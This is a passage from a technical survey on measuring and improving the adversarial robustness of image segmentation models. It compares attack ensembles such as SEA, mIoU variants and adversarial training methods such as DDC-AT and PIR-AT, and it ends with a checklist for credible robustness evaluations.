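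Early attacks on SAM needed to know the exact location of the prompt, according to *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025). Later ones exploit the way SAM works. An image encoder E processes the picture without the prompt, and a small decoder then combines the result with whatever the user indicates. The attacker can therefore ignore the prompt and push the encoder's output as far as possible from its clean value:

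$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\|E(x+\delta)-E(x)\|$$

The model then uses the same damaged encoding for every prompt. *SAM Encoder Breach* notes that researchers have barely tested whether such perturbations also transfer to other models built on SAM.

Attackers can also optimise for many possible prompts at once, as EOT does for many possible views. *Robust SAM* (2025) reports that earlier attacks transferred poorly between prompt types, and that its own cross-prompt attack transfers better on both SAM and its video successor, SAM 2. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) presents a cross-prompt attack on SAM 2 that is also universal. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) extends the idea to models that segment a concept instead of a chosen location.

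The study of roof decals also reports results for CLIPSeg, a segmentation model prompted with text. Over three optimisation runs, the printable decal made CLIPSeg miss an average of 43% of vehicles with the prompt "a car" and 41% with "a parked car". The unoptimised design already made it miss 33% and 37%, so the adversarial pattern added only 11 and 4 points. Decals optimised with a standard set of digital colours, many of which the printer couldn't reproduce, raised the miss rates to 55% and 54%. With a third prompt, "a vehicle seen from above", CLIPSeg found no vehicles even without a decal, so the decals' effect couldn't be measured.

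## How should the robustness of a segmentation model be measured?

A segmentation model returns a partly wrong map for each attacked image. An evaluator has to summarize thousands of these maps in a few numbers and decide which of several attacks on an image did the most damage. Both tasks depend on the measure used, and the most common measure, mIoU, makes them difficult.

### Why an attacker can't minimise mIoU one image at a time

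Most evaluations compute mIoU from pixel counts pooled over the whole test set. For a class s, let TP be the number of pixels the model correctly labels as s, FN the number it misses, and FP the number it wrongly labels as s. The class covers N = TP + FN pixels in total, so

$$\mathrm{IoU}_s=\frac{TP_s}{TP_s+FN_s+FP_s}=\frac{TP_s}{N_s+FP_s}$$

An attack can't change N, which depends only on the correct maps. It can lower TP in images that contain the class and raise FP in any image.

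How much one perturbation lowers the mIoU depends on what happens in the other images of the test set. Suppose the test set has 10,000 bus pixels, all in one image, and the model labels them correctly. If an attack on a second image makes the model label 10,000 road pixels "bus", the IoU of "bus" falls from 100% to 50%. But if another attack had already made the model mislabel all the real bus pixels, the IoU would be zero and the false bus pixels would not lower it further. To find the lowest possible mIoU, an attacker would therefore have to optimise the perturbations of the whole test set together, which Croce and colleagues consider impractical.

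### A bound that splits by image

Croce and colleagues get around this problem with an upper bound. The images affect one another only through FP in the denominator. Dropping it can only make the fraction larger, so for K classes

$$\mathrm{mIoU}=\frac1K\sum_{s}\frac{TP_s}{N_s+FP_s}\;\le\;\frac1K\sum_{s}\frac{TP_s}{N_s}$$

The right-hand side is the class-balanced accuracy, the share of correctly labelled pixels in each class, averaged over the classes. Because N is fixed, the sum can be regrouped by image:

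$$\frac1K\sum_s\frac{TP_s}{N_s}=\sum_{\text{images } i}\;\left(\frac1K\sum_{a\in i}\frac{\mathbb{1}[\text{pixel } a \text{ is correct}]}{N_{y_a}}\right)$$

Each image now has its own term, which an attacker can minimise separately. The number of correct pixels still has no useful gradient, so Croce and colleagues replace it with masked cross-entropy and keep the weight 1/N, which gives the class-balanced loss already described. A pixel from a class that fills 1% of the dataset gets 50 times the weight of one from a class that fills half of it.

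A low upper bound guarantees a low mIoU, but mIoU can still be low when the bound is high. For example, suppose a single image has 90,000 background pixels and 10,000 cat pixels. Attack A makes the model label 20,000 background pixels "cat", while attack B makes it label the whole cat "background".

| | Pixel accuracy | Class-balanced accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A: 20,000 background pixels become "cat" | 80% | 89% | 56% |
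| Attack B: 10,000 cat pixels become "background" | 90% | 50% | 45% |

A looks more harmful under pixel accuracy, but B looks more harmful under both mIoU and the bound. The bound is close to the true mIoU for B but far above it for A, because it ignores how much 20,000 false cat pixels lower the IoU of "cat". An attack based on the bound is good at erasing small classes, but the bound doesn't specifically reward spreading a small class's label over other parts of the image.

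### SEA: three attacks and the worst result for each image

The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) by Croce and colleagues is a counterpart to AutoAttack. Its 2024 version attacks every image three times, once each with masked cross-entropy, its class-balanced version, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Each attack runs APGD for 300 steps with the shrinking budget described earlier. Croce and colleagues chose 300 steps because accuracy and mIoU fell substantially between 50 and 300 steps, but only about 0.1 points more by 500. The three attacks total 900 steps per image, or 1.3 million for the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC.

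SEA then keeps the worst result for each image. This is simple for pixel accuracy, because the choice for one image doesn't affect any other. It is much harder for mIoU, because the best choice for one image depends on the rest, and three candidates for each of 1,449 images give about 10⁶⁹¹ possible combinations. SEA therefore uses a greedy search, which makes one choice at a time and keeps whatever lowers the pooled mIoU at that point. The search may miss the combination with the lowest mIoU, but its result is still an upper bound on the model's robust mIoU, since every perturbation stays within the budget.

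The 2023 version of the paper describes a different SEA, with four attacks. Instead of a class-balanced loss, it includes the SegPGD loss and a masked spherical loss, which lowers the correct class's logit relative to the length of the pixel's logit vector. It also picks each image's perturbation by pixel accuracy and uses the same perturbation to calculate mIoU. In the example above, it would pick attack A and report the higher mIoU.

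The two versions give different results. The 2023 version left a PASCAL VOC model with 71.2% pixel accuracy and 37.0% mIoU at 8/255. The 2024 version left a model trained by the same recipe with 71.7% and 34.6%. The models may not be identical, but a lower mIoU is expected from the new loss and the greedy search.

For the 2024 version, Croce and colleagues also measured each attack and each pair of attacks separately:

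| Attacks on a robust PASCAL VOC model | Accuracy at 8/255 | mIoU at 8/255 | Accuracy at 12/255 | mIoU at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked cross-entropy | 74.0% | 40.6% | 31.5% | 10.3% |
| Class-balanced masked cross-entropy | 77.5% | 38.4% | 36.9% | 6.7% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 73.9% | 41.3% | 38.6% | 15.1% |
| Both masked losses | 73.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 5.6% |
| Masked cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon | 72.2% | 35.2% | 29.4% | 6.0% |
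| Class-balanced and Jensen-Shannon | 73.0% | 34.7% | 32.6% | 5.6% |
| All three (SEA) | 71.7% | 34.6% | 28.1% | 5.5% |

At 8/255, SEA leaves accuracy 2.2 points lower than the best single attack does, and mIoU 3.8 points lower. At 4/255, combining the attacks gains almost nothing. At 12/255, the two masked losses together left 31.6% accuracy, although one of them alone left 31.5%. The worst case over both losses can't be higher than the result for either one, so the two figures probably come from separate runs with different random starting points.

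An ensemble of attacks helps partly because it makes up for weak optimisation. In the 2023 version, Croce and colleagues compared six losses using only 100 steps at a constant budget. At 12/255, the best loss left 38.8% accuracy, and combining the losses lowered this by almost 7 points, to 31.9%. With 300 steps and a shrinking budget, the best single attack left 31.5%, and combining three attacks lowered this by only 3.4 points.

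All of SEA's attacks follow the model's gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients could defeat all of them. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for this reason, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that SEA needs a similar complement. They offer two pieces of evidence that their models don't mask gradients. First, accuracy keeps falling as the perturbation budget grows, so the gradients are still useful to the attack. Second, attacks transferred from other models are much weaker than SEA. If a transferred attack had done more damage, the white-box result would have been suspect. One of their ADE20K models labels 69.1% of pixels correctly without an attack. At 8/255, this fell to 68.6% with a perturbation computed on an ordinary model, 63.1% with one computed on another adversarially trained model, and 33.3% with SEA.

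### Class-wise and image-wise mIoU

The mIoU pooled over the test set gives large objects more influence than small ones. Halmosi and colleagues call it class-wise mIoU and compare it with image-wise mIoU, which computes the IoU within each image before averaging. For N images and C classes, with n for the image and c for the class, the two are

$$\mathrm{CmIoU}=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\sum_n TP_{cn}}{\sum_n\left(TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn}\right)}$$

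$$\mathrm{NmIoU}=\frac{1}{NC}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{TP_{cn}}{TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn}}$$

Two images each show one bird, which covers 100,000 pixels in the first image and 1,000 in the second. Under attack, the model still outlines the large bird perfectly but misses the small one completely. The pooled IoU of "bird" is 100,000/101,000, or 0.99. The IoU is 1 in the first image and 0 in the second, so the average over images is 0.50. If the model had completely missed the large bird instead, the pooled IoU would be 0.01 and the average over images would still be 0.50.

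Class-wise mIoU is the natural measure if every pixel matters equally, as it might when measuring the area of farmland. Image-wise mIoU is better for finding out whether an attack can make objects vanish. Because it is an average over images, an evaluator can also find the exact worst case among the attacks tried by choosing the attack with the lowest mIoU for each image, without a greedy search.

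However, image-wise mIoU can also hide the loss of small objects. If the two birds were in the same photograph, the IoU of "bird" would be 0.99 by either method. Similarly, a model can miss a distant pedestrian with almost no effect on the score if another pedestrian stands close to the camera. Counting the individual objects that the model still finds would reveal this, but neither formula does so.

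Image-wise mIoU can also overstate trivial errors. A class that is neither present in an image nor predicted there has an undefined IoU (zero divided by zero), and the scores that Halmosi and colleagues report only make sense if the calculation skips such classes. But if a model outlines a cat and its background almost perfectly and labels ten stray pixels "dog", the class "dog" counts with an IoU of zero, and the image's score falls from nearly 100% to about 67%. A low image-wise score can therefore mean either that objects are missing from the predicted map or that the map contains a few pixels of absent classes. Readers need the predicted maps to distinguish these cases. A histogram of per-image scores helps find the worst ones.

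### Ten attacks instead of three

Halmosi and colleagues suspected that even SEA missed successful perturbations, so they ran ten attacks on every image at a budget of 8/255. Four come from the 2023 version of SEA. Another four are minimum-norm attacks (ALMA prox, PDPGD, and DAG with two step sizes). When a minimum-norm attack produced a perturbation above the budget, they scaled it down to fit.

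The remaining two are their own and use projected Adam (PAdam). Adam is an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and adapts the step for each pixel value. PAdam adds PGD's projection back into the budget. Each PAdam attack runs for 200 steps. One maximises ordinary cross-entropy. The other, PAdam-Cos, minimises the cosine between all the logits of the map and the correct answer, treating each as one long vector. For M pixels this cosine is

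$$\cos=\frac{\sum_{a}u_{a,y_a}}{\sqrt{M}\;\|u\|_2}$$

where the sum adds the correct class's logit at every pixel. CosPGD also uses a cosine, but computes one for each pixel and uses it to weight the cross-entropy. In PAdam-Cos, every pixel has equal weight in the sum, and dividing by the overall length stops the attack from succeeding merely by rescaling the logits.

The table shows the image-wise mIoU of four versions of DeepLabV3 for Cityscapes under each attack. One is an ordinary model, DDC-AT was trained partly on attacked images, and the other two were trained only on images attacked with PGD or SegPGD.

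| Attack | Ordinary | DDC-AT | PGD training | SegPGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.18% | 49.63% | 33.37% | 32.68% |
| PAdam, cross-entropy | 1.39% | 1.09% | 20.66% | **23.11%** |
| PAdam-Cos | **0.00%** | **0.64%** | 22.58% | 25.40% |
| SEA, Jensen-Shannon | 0.67% | 0.74% | **17.15%** | 25.14% |
| SEA, masked cross-entropy | 1.51% | 1.03% | 18.13% | 26.23% |
| SEA, masked spherical | 1.53% | 0.73% | 20.95% | 28.41% |
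| SEA, SegPGD loss | 1.73% | 2.81% | 17.74% | 25.48% |
| ALMA prox | 1.87% | 1.35% | 30.86% | 30.53% |
| DAG, step size 0.001 | 5.48% | 45.29% | 33.51% | 32.80% |
| DAG, step size 0.003 | 1.04% | 20.80% | 33.51% | 32.80% |
| PDPGD | 1.48% | 11.22% | 32.34% | 31.87% |
| Worst result for each image | 0.00% | 0.02% | 15.86% | 21.82% |

The strongest attack depends on the model. PAdam-Cos is strongest on the ordinary model and DDC-AT, and Jensen-Shannon is strongest on the model trained with PGD. On the model trained with SegPGD, the strongest attack uses plain cross-entropy, even though that loss did worst in comparisons of losses under a shared optimiser. An evaluator who had dropped it because of those comparisons would have reported 25.14% for this model instead of 23.11%.

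Taking the worst result for each image lowers the score by another 1.29 points on both of the last two models. On the ordinary model, PAdam-Cos alone already brings the score to zero, so it can't fall further. Some of the drop may come from making ten attempts instead of one, but the spread within a column shows that the choice of attacks matters. With the smaller step size, DAG left DDC-AT at 45.29%, close to its clean score, and tripling the step size brought this down to 20.80%. DDC-AT would therefore have seemed fairly robust if tested only with DAG, even though it has no robustness to the combined attacks.

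The paper's supplement lists the same scores but gives different attack names for most of the rows. The names here come from the main text, and they match the paper's discussion and the order of attacks in its charts.

The supplement also shows that the pooled, class-wise mIoU is difficult to minimise. For both kinds of mIoU, Halmosi and colleagues select the attack that gives each image its lowest mIoU. Across the attacks tried, this always minimises the image-wise score but only approximately minimises the class-wise one. On PASCAL VOC, the ten attacks combined left one DeepLabV3 model with a class-wise mIoU of 6.20%, while one of the ten alone left a slightly lower 6.15%. For a PSPNet model, the figures were 5.37% combined and 5.34% for a single attack.

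### Why published numbers don't match

Two papers can report different results for the same model, dataset and attack budget, because the results also depend on steps taken before and after the attack.

| | Preparation of PASCAL VOC images | Measures reported |
|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT and SegPGD papers | Overlapping tiles, with predictions averaged where tiles overlap | Class-wise mIoU |
| Croce and colleagues | Resized to 512 × 512 pixels, then cropped to the central 473 × 473 | Pixel accuracy, class-wise mIoU |
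| Halmosi and colleagues | One side scaled to 512 pixels, no cropping | Pixel accuracy, class-wise and image-wise mIoU |

**Resizing and cropping.** Resizing a photograph to a square distorts it, and the central crop then removes 15% of its area. Halmosi and colleagues keep the whole photograph in its original proportions. Their main text sets the longer side to 512 pixels, but their supplement sets the shorter side to that length. For a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, following the supplement produces an image with 78% more pixels. Some details of the earlier procedures were undocumented, so Halmosi and colleagues had to find them in the original code. Once they copied those procedures, they could reproduce the published scores.

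**Tiles and mirror images.** Averaging the predictions of overlapping tiles works like a small ensemble and improves the segmentation map. The attack in the DDC-AT and SegPGD papers runs on each tile separately, so a pixel in an overlap can receive a different perturbation in each tile, and the attacked tiles may not form one consistent image. On clean images only, both papers also average the prediction with the one for the mirror image, which raises the clean score considerably. The clean and attacked scores therefore come from different systems, and part of the difference between them is not caused by the attack.

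A high robust accuracy on PASCAL VOC means little unless the model also does well on the foreground, because background makes up 74% of the pixels in the validation set. A program that ignores the photograph and labels everything "background" has a pixel accuracy of 74% at any attack budget, slightly above the 71.7% that the robust model in the earlier table kept under SEA. The program's mIoU is only 3.5%, because 20 of the 21 classes score zero. Under the ten attacks, one adversarially trained PSPNet labeled 46.15% of all pixels correctly but only 9.06% of foreground pixels.

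Even without an attack, the treatment of the background and the type of averaging can change an mIoU enormously. Halmosi and colleagues report these scores for one ordinary PSPNet on clean PASCAL VOC images:

| | Background counted | Background ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Class-wise mIoU | 68.87% | 78.84% |
| Image-wise mIoU | 70.70% | 43.41% |

Ignoring background pixels raises the class-wise score, probably because predictions that extend past an object's outline into the background are no longer penalized. The image-wise score falls, probably because background is an easy class and is often one of only two or three in a single image, compared with one of 21 in the pooled average. According to Croce and colleagues, the background in ADE20K is hard to predict, and counting it lowers an ordinary model's pixel accuracy from 80.2% to 75.5%.

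The attack itself may also leave out some pixels. On PASCAL VOC, four of the ten attacks, the minimum-norm ones, didn't try to change the background. They therefore targeted only about a quarter of the pixels, so their effect on overall pixel accuracy can't be compared directly with that of the other six, which targeted the background too.

**The optimiser and the number of steps** can matter more than which attack is used, as the widely differing results for CosPGD showed. Recent papers don't always use as many steps as SEA. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) compares its attack with PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and one other attack over 3 to 50 steps and reports only mIoU. Its attack brings the mIoU below 3% by the tenth step, but the comparison doesn't include SEA.

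### Does SemSegBench provide a common standard?

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) is the closest equivalent to RobustBench for segmentation. It covers 76 trained segmentation models on four datasets. Its code builds on mmsegmentation, a widely used library, so every model runs in the same framework and new ones are easy to add. It tests each model with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, and separately with 15 kinds of ordinary image corruption, such as fog, blur and noise. The published results include 2,052 evaluations of segmentation models.

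They summarise the attacks in a reliability measure, the lowest mIoU a model scores under any of them. The notation includes the norm, the budget and the number of steps, which prevents some of the confusion described above. But this measure uses the single strongest attack on the whole dataset, which is a weaker test than using the strongest attack on each image. On the robust model in the SEA table, the lowest mIoU under any single attack at 8/255 was 38.4%, and combining the attacks image by image lowered it to 34.6%.

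The analysis also stops at 20 steps. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that earlier work has shown this to be enough, especially for comparing models. That is probably true for ordinary models, which a good attack can break completely in ten steps, but doubtful for robust ones, since SEA was still improving substantially between 50 and 300 steps. More steps can also reverse the ranking of two models, as happened with PSPNet and DeepLabV3.

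A budget of 8/255 also makes models hard to rank, because almost every model in the benchmark fails completely. The researchers call these attacks too strong for studying correlations. They learn more from attacks with an ℓ₂ budget, under which models that do better on clean images also tend to be more robust. They also find that mIoU, pixel accuracy and class-balanced accuracy correlate strongly across models. The measures still aren't interchangeable for a robust model, which may segment the background and large objects correctly under attack but miss the small ones.

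*SemSegBench & DetecBench* is therefore a good shared tool for comparing ordinary architectures, but it doesn't set a minimum test for robustness claims, as AutoAttack does for classifiers. Its main analysis includes neither SEA nor image-wise mIoU. SEA is the best candidate for that minimum test, although results from the set of ten attacks show that it shouldn't be the only one.

### A checklist for a credible evaluation

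1. Test several budgets, including one large enough to break almost any model. If accuracy levels off far above zero, either the attack is failing or the model largely ignores its input.
2. Use several losses and at least two optimisers. The strongest attack changes with the model and the budget, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be.
3. Increase the number of steps until the score stops falling, and publish the curve. Three hundred steps were enough for SEA on one robust model, but another model may need more.
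4. Include an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients, such as a transfer or query attack. A defence that hides its gradients can defeat every attack in SEA at once.
5. Attack the complete system, including any compression, tiling or averaging. A perturbation computed without these steps may lose its effect when they are switched on, which makes the system look more robust than it is.
6. Keep the worst result for each image, and choose it separately for each measure. The perturbation that flips the most pixels may leave a small object intact.
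7. Report pixel accuracy, class-wise mIoU and image-wise mIoU, for clean and attacked images processed in the same way. Each can hide a failure that another reveals, and without a comparable clean score it is impossible to say how much damage the attack did.
8. Give the results with and without the background, next to the score of a program that always predicts the most common class. On PASCAL VOC, that program is a surprisingly strong competitor in pixel accuracy.
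9. State the image size, the cropping and the version of each attack, and publish the trained model. The SegPGD models weren't public, so Croce and colleagues could only quote their original scores, and Halmosi and colleagues had to train their own copies to test them.

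## Which segmentation models withstand strong attacks?

Most of the adversarially trained segmentation models published since 2020 had almost no robustness once other groups attacked them properly. The main exceptions are the models of Croce and colleagues, who start adversarial training from a classifier that is already robust. Under the strongest attacks so far, their PASCAL VOC models keep most of their accuracy at a budget of 4/255. At 8/255 they still label most pixels correctly but apparently miss many small objects.

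### Half clean, half attacked

Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020), in *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*, made one of the first attempts to adapt adversarial training to segmentation. They wanted a model that also does well on clean images, so half of each training batch is clean and half is attacked:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\tfrac12 L(\theta,x,y)+\tfrac12 L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

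Here δ is the perturbation that a three-step attack finds against the current weights.

Their method, DDC-AT, also adds branches to the network during training. It divides the pixels among the branches according to how they respond to a perturbation, since the predicted labels of pixels near the decision boundary flip easily and those of other pixels are stable, and it updates this division as the network learns. Xu and colleagues remove the added branches after training, so the finished model is no larger or slower than an ordinary one. On PASCAL VOC, they reported that a PSPNet trained this way had an mIoU of 76.0% on clean images and 33.8% after six attack steps.

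SegPGD-AT keeps the equal mix but generates the attacked images with SegPGD, in three or seven steps. SegPGD causes the network to misclassify more pixels than PGD does in the same number of steps, so the network trains on harder examples with about the same amount of computation. According to *SegPGD*, a PSPNet trained with seven steps kept an mIoU of 19.23% under 100 steps of PGD. The DDC-AT model kept 10.51% in the same test, less than a third of the original figure.

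The score of DDC-AT kept falling as the attacks improved:

| Attack on the DDC-AT PSPNet at 8/255 | mIoU left on PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|
| Six steps, in the original paper | 33.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.5% |
| SegPGD, 300 steps | 1.3% |
| SEA | 0.0% |

Image preparation also differed between the papers, but that can't explain a fall to zero.

Croce and colleagues, who ran the last two tests, also found that DDC-AT fails at much smaller budgets. At 2/255, its pixel accuracy falls to 3.9% under SegPGD and 0.2% under SEA. A model that gets 96% of pixels wrong has already failed, although Croce and colleagues describe the SegPGD result as indicating some robustness.

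DDC-AT did have some effect, but you have to look below 1/255 to see it. Matyasko and colleagues attacked ordinary and DDC-AT versions of PSPNet with TsallisPGD and measured these pixel accuracies:

| Budget | VOC, ordinary | VOC, DDC-AT | Cityscapes, ordinary | Cityscapes, DDC-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 32.4% | 67.0% | 7.2% | 62.9% |
| 0.5/255 | 4.3% | 28.1% | 0.2% | 27.3% |
| 1/255 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 4.1% |

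The training roughly doubles the size of the perturbation an attacker needs on PASCAL VOC and increases it more on Cityscapes. But nearly all of this gain is for perturbations so small that rounding to whole pixel values would mostly erase them.

### Is the clean half to blame?

Halmosi and colleagues were suspicious of these models because they did almost as well as ordinary ones on clean images, whereas robust classifiers normally have lower clean accuracy. The researchers ran their ten attacks at 8/255 on DDC-AT, on SegPGD-AT, and on a simpler baseline from Xu and colleagues that uses PGD with the same equal mix. In their main results, on PSPNet and DeepLabV3 with both PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes, no half-and-half model kept more than 0.51% pixel accuracy or 0.12% mIoU.

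For SegPGD-AT, this evidence is indirect because Halmosi and colleagues had to train their own copies. Their PSPNet copy has a clean class-wise mIoU of 51.59% on PASCAL VOC, while the original reportedly had 74.5%. Different image preparation explains part of the gap, but the published DDC-AT model lost only about 8 points when they evaluated it the same way, so the copy probably differs from the original. Even so, the original would have to be very different to withstand strong attacks, because every other half-and-half model they tested failed.

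They then retrained the PGD and SegPGD versions with the same settings, but attacked every training image. The table shows the results for PSPNet on PASCAL VOC, with the clean score before the slash and the score under the ten attacks after it.

| Training | Pixel accuracy | Accuracy on foreground pixels | Class-wise mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.85 / 0.00% | 87.63 / 0.00% | 68.87 / 0.00% | 70.70 / 0.00% |
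| DDC-AT | 91.42 / 0.00% | 86.98 / 0.00% | 67.53 / 0.00% | 69.32 / 0.00% |
| PGD, half attacked | 91.23 / 0.51% | 86.71 / 0.04% | 66.73 / 0.06% | 68.46 / 0.12% |
| SegPGD, half attacked | 88.19 / 0.19% | 67.34 / 0.00% | 51.59 / 0.02% | 55.76 / 0.05% |
| PGD, all attacked | 79.26 / 39.25% | 40.59 / 8.15% | 24.31 / 5.37% | 37.01 / 11.35% |
| SegPGD, all attacked | 79.12 / 46.15% | 38.46 / 9.06% | 23.27 / 5.88% | 36.10 / 13.31% |

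Removing the clean images raised the PGD model's accuracy under attack from almost zero to 39.25%, so the equal mix was a large part of the problem. The mix may have hurt because the clean half keeps rewarding the fragile features that ordinary models rely on, while a few attack steps don't penalise them enough.

On PASCAL VOC, robustness comes with a severe loss of clean performance. The model's clean accuracy of 79.26% is only about 5 points above what labelling every pixel "background" would achieve, and it gets most foreground pixels wrong even without an attack. It has mainly learned to classify background pixels correctly, with or without an attack.

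Training on attacked images alone worked better on Cityscapes. The PSPNet trained with SegPGD labelled 83.32% of pixels correctly on clean images and 69.84% under attack, while the one trained with PGD fell from 83.83% to 51.45%. This supports part of the original argument for SegPGD-AT, because the better training attack produced a more robust model with almost the same clean accuracy. But the SegPGD model's class-wise mIoU on clean images was only 31.19%, less than half the ordinary model's 66.28%.

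### Starting from a robust classifier

Training only on attacked images doesn't guarantee robustness either. Croce and colleagues trained a UPerNet segmentation model with a ConvNeXt-T backbone this way for 50 epochs, using two attack steps. Under attacks of size 4/255, its accuracy fell to 2.6% and its mIoU to 0.1%. Its clean scores were practically the same as the ordinary model's, which was again a warning sign that it wasn't robust. The same number of epochs and steps is enough to train a robust ImageNet classifier.

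More attack steps and more epochs help, but they require more computation. Training with k steps takes about k + 1 times as much as ordinary training. Croce and colleagues therefore proposed PIR-AT (pre-trained ImageNet robust adversarial training), which takes the segmentation model's backbone from an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier instead of the usual ordinarily trained one. The decoder, which turns the backbone's features into a map, starts from random weights as usual. The whole network then trains on images attacked with PGD at a budget of 4/255.

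The training attack uses plain cross-entropy, even though that loss is poor for testing robustness. Croce and colleagues also tried training with their stronger attack losses but found no improvement.

The next table compares the two starting points on PASCAL VOC. Results are pixel accuracy followed by class-wise mIoU under SEA. The cost column is the number of epochs times k + 1, so one unit is roughly one epoch of ordinary training.

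| Starting classifier | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 2.6 / 0.1% | 0.0 / 0.0% | 0.0 / 0.0% | 93.4 / 77.4% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 86.7 / 60.8% | 50.2 / 21.0% | 9.3 / 2.4% | 92.9 / 75.9% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 86.5 / 59.6% | 44.1 / 16.6% | 4.6 / 0.1% | 93.1 / 76.3% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 86.7 / 59.0% | 65.3 / 28.2% | 22.0 / 4.7% | 91.9 / 73.1% |
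| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 88.6 / 64.9% | 71.7 / 34.6% | 28.1 / 5.5% | 92.7 / 75.2% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 88.6 / 64.8% | 71.5 / 35.1% | 23.7 / 5.1% | 92.8 / 75.5% |

The main result, in the fifth row, is that the model keeps 71.7% accuracy and an mIoU of 34.6% at 8/255, twice the training budget. The paper gives the model's clean mIoU as 75.9% in one place and 75.2% in another, compared with 77.2% for an ordinary model. It therefore loses only one or two points of mIoU on clean images, whereas the models that Halmosi and colleagues trained only on attacked images lost half or more of theirs.

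On ADE20K, the same design keeps 55.5% accuracy and an mIoU of 17.2% at 4/255, down from 70.5% and 31.7% on clean images. Croce and colleagues believe these were the first robust models for that dataset. Robustness reduced clean performance more on this dataset. A model adversarially trained with only two attack steps from an ordinary initialization scored 73.4% and 36.4% on clean images but had almost no robustness.

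### Does robustness carry over from classification?

Robustness does transfer from classification to segmentation, in the sense that a robust classifier is a much better starting point for training. With two steps and 50 epochs, changing only the starting point raised accuracy at 4/255 from 2.6% to 86.7%. The classifier had learned only to name the main object in ImageNet photographs, but the robustness it learned was also useful for labelling individual pixels in other datasets.

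But on PASCAL VOC, the robust start mostly shortens training. With 300 epochs instead of 50, the ordinary start performed about as well at 4/255 and 8/255, with a slightly higher mIoU at 8/255. The robust start kept a clear lead in accuracy only at 12/255. The sixfold reduction in epochs also excludes the training needed to make the classifier robust, which researchers can ignore only because others have already trained and published such classifiers.

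A robust start may have a more lasting benefit on ADE20K. After 128 epochs with five steps, it led an ordinary start by 3.3 points in accuracy and 4.4 in mIoU at 4/255. Even 32 epochs from a robust start gave higher accuracy (56.2%) than 128 from an ordinary one (52.2%). It is unclear whether training even longer from an ordinary start would close the gap, as it did on PASCAL VOC. With a robust start, going from 32 to 128 epochs raised mIoU from 13.7% to 17.2%, while accuracy fell slightly to 55.5%.

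All these models were also adversarially trained on segmentation itself, so the comparison doesn't show that a robust backbone is enough on its own. The choice of network also matters a lot. At 8/255, a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, trained by the same PIR-AT recipe, kept only 50.6% accuracy and an mIoU of 11.2%. Replacing it with UPerNet and its newer backbone raised accuracy by 21 points, while starting from a robust backbone raised UPerNet's accuracy by about 6. A larger version of the newer backbone, ConvNeXt-S, made little difference, with slightly lower accuracy (71.0%) and slightly higher mIoU (36.4%).

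This also complicates the comparison with SegPGD-AT, for which Croce and colleagues quote an mIoU of 17.0% at 8/255. That is half the score of their UPerNet but higher than that of their PSPNet, the architecture used for SegPGD-AT. They note that SegPGD-AT was trained directly at 8/255 with seven steps and tested with 100 steps of SegPGD, a much weaker test than SEA. Given how the half-and-half copies did against ten attacks, the weaker test is probably the main reason SegPGD-AT scored higher than their PSPNet.

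### Large objects survive, small ones don't

Two other groups have attacked the published PIR-AT models and measured pixel accuracies close to the original ones. At 8/255, Matyasko and colleagues combined several versions of their Tsallis attack and reduced the PASCAL VOC model to 71.2% accuracy and 36.3% mIoU, compared with 71.7% and 34.6% under SEA. At 4/255, accuracy was 88.6% under both ensembles. Halmosi and colleagues measured 70.57% accuracy at 8/255 on the version with the larger backbone, compared with the original 71.0%.

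They dispute what the remaining correct pixels show. They compared class-wise mIoU with image-wise mIoU, which is more sensitive to small objects. The table compares the smaller-backbone PIR-AT UPerNet with the PSPNet trained only on images attacked with SegPGD. All attacked scores are for perturbations of up to 8/255 on PASCAL VOC.

| Measure | PIR-AT, clean / attacked | SegPGD, all attacked, clean / attacked |
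|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on foreground pixels | 86.39 / 52.99% | 38.46 / 9.06% |
| Class-wise mIoU | 72.09 / 32.79% | 23.27 / 5.88% |
| Image-wise mIoU | 74.07 / 13.20% | 36.10 / 13.31% |
| Image-wise mIoU without background | 42.29 / 7.31% | 13.55 / 3.59% |

Under attack, PIR-AT's class-wise mIoU is more than five times the other model's, but their image-wise scores are almost identical. The larger PIR-AT model shows the same pattern, with a class-wise mIoU of 32.66% under attack and an image-wise mIoU of 7.51% without background.

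Halmosi and colleagues suggest that a size bias explains this. PIR-AT may protect large objects, which contribute most of the pixels to the class-wise score, and sacrifice small ones. The predicted maps in their two examples with birds fit this explanation. The attacks delete the small birds completely, while much of the large bird survives, especially in PIR-AT's map.

However, the image-wise score may exaggerate the bias, because it also drops sharply when a few pixels are wrongly labeled as classes that are not in the image. This may explain why, even on clean images, PIR-AT labels 86% of foreground pixels correctly but has an image-wise mIoU, excluding background, of only 42%.

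A more direct test would group the objects by size and count how many in each group the model still finds. Until someone does that, the size bias is a well-supported explanation for part of the drop, but how large a part is uncertain.

The test also used twice PIR-AT's training budget of 4/255. At 4/255, the class-wise mIoU is 64.9%, about 10 points below the clean score, so a size bias could hide much less damage. An image-wise score at that budget would show whether the model still segments small objects correctly.

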